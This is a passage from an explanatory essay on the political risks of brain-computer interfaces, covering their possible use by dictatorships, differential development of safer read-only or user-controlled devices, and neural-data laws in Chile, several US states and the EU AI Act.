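Interfaces would have to reach billions of people to protect humanity in the way Musk describes, but they might secure a dictatorship by reaching only the few thousand people who command its soldiers and police. A regime could also force its officers to accept risks that no regulator would allow for healthy volunteers. So if the technology ever becomes good enough for either purpose, it could be used for oppression decades before universal merging is possible. Wide adoption would not necessarily help, since a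 regime that took over a country where people already had implants that can write to the brain would only need to change the software.

### Which devices to build first

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they protect against. Supporters of differential neurotechnology development apply this idea to brain devices. They would fund devices that treat illness or reduce risk rather than those that make it easy to change people's motives. A device that only reads brain signals is safer than one that also writes to the brain, and one that decodes signals on a chip under the user's control is safer than one that sends them to a company. A patent pool, in which inventors license their patents together, could stop a single firm from controlling a safety feature that everyone needs.

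It can be hard to tell which devices would protect people. An accurate lie detector might help rival AI companies trust each other. Companies could promise not to build certain dangerous systems, and the makers of AI chips could refuse to sell to any company that failed a test of that promise. But the detector would also be ideal for testing the loyalty of generals. It protects people only while they can refuse the test without going to prison, and a company that can't buy chips without passing isn't entirely free to refuse.

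Reading from the brain and writing to it are also difficult to separate. Merge Labs chose ultrasound partly because it might alter brain activity as well as detect it. Blindsight has to write to the brain to put images there, and delaying it would harm blind people now to prevent an abuse that may never happen. Sumner Norman, one of Merge's founders, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". That makes a ban on enhancement hard to define, but regulators could still set narrower rules. They could allow an implant that writes to the visual cortex while requiring hardware that can't stimulate regions involved in mood, and they could require a switch that works without the company's permission.

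### Laws on neural data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete Guido Girardi's brain data. Girardi, a former senator, had campaigned for the amendment and then bought one of the headsets.

In the United States, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have extended their privacy laws to neural data. Connecticut's law, the newest, took effect in July 2026. Colorado's law protects the data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so it might not cover an implant maker that studied Ines's signals to learn how she reacts to risk. California's law has no such condition and lets people limit what a business does with their neural data. But it exempts data from clinical trials, and nearly every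 American with an implanted interface is in one.

These laws mostly concern what companies may do with recordings. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating what a device may do to a brain. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means. If the maker of Ines's implant nudged her towards the cable, the ban might apply, but she would have to discover the nudge and prove the harm. An aspiring dictator would probably begin with military or national security uses, which the Act does not cover.

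Courts can't restrain a government that already controls them, so legal protection has to come earlier. A constitutional right like Chile's could help by giving police officers and soldiers grounds to refuse when an elected government first tries to make implants a condition of the job.
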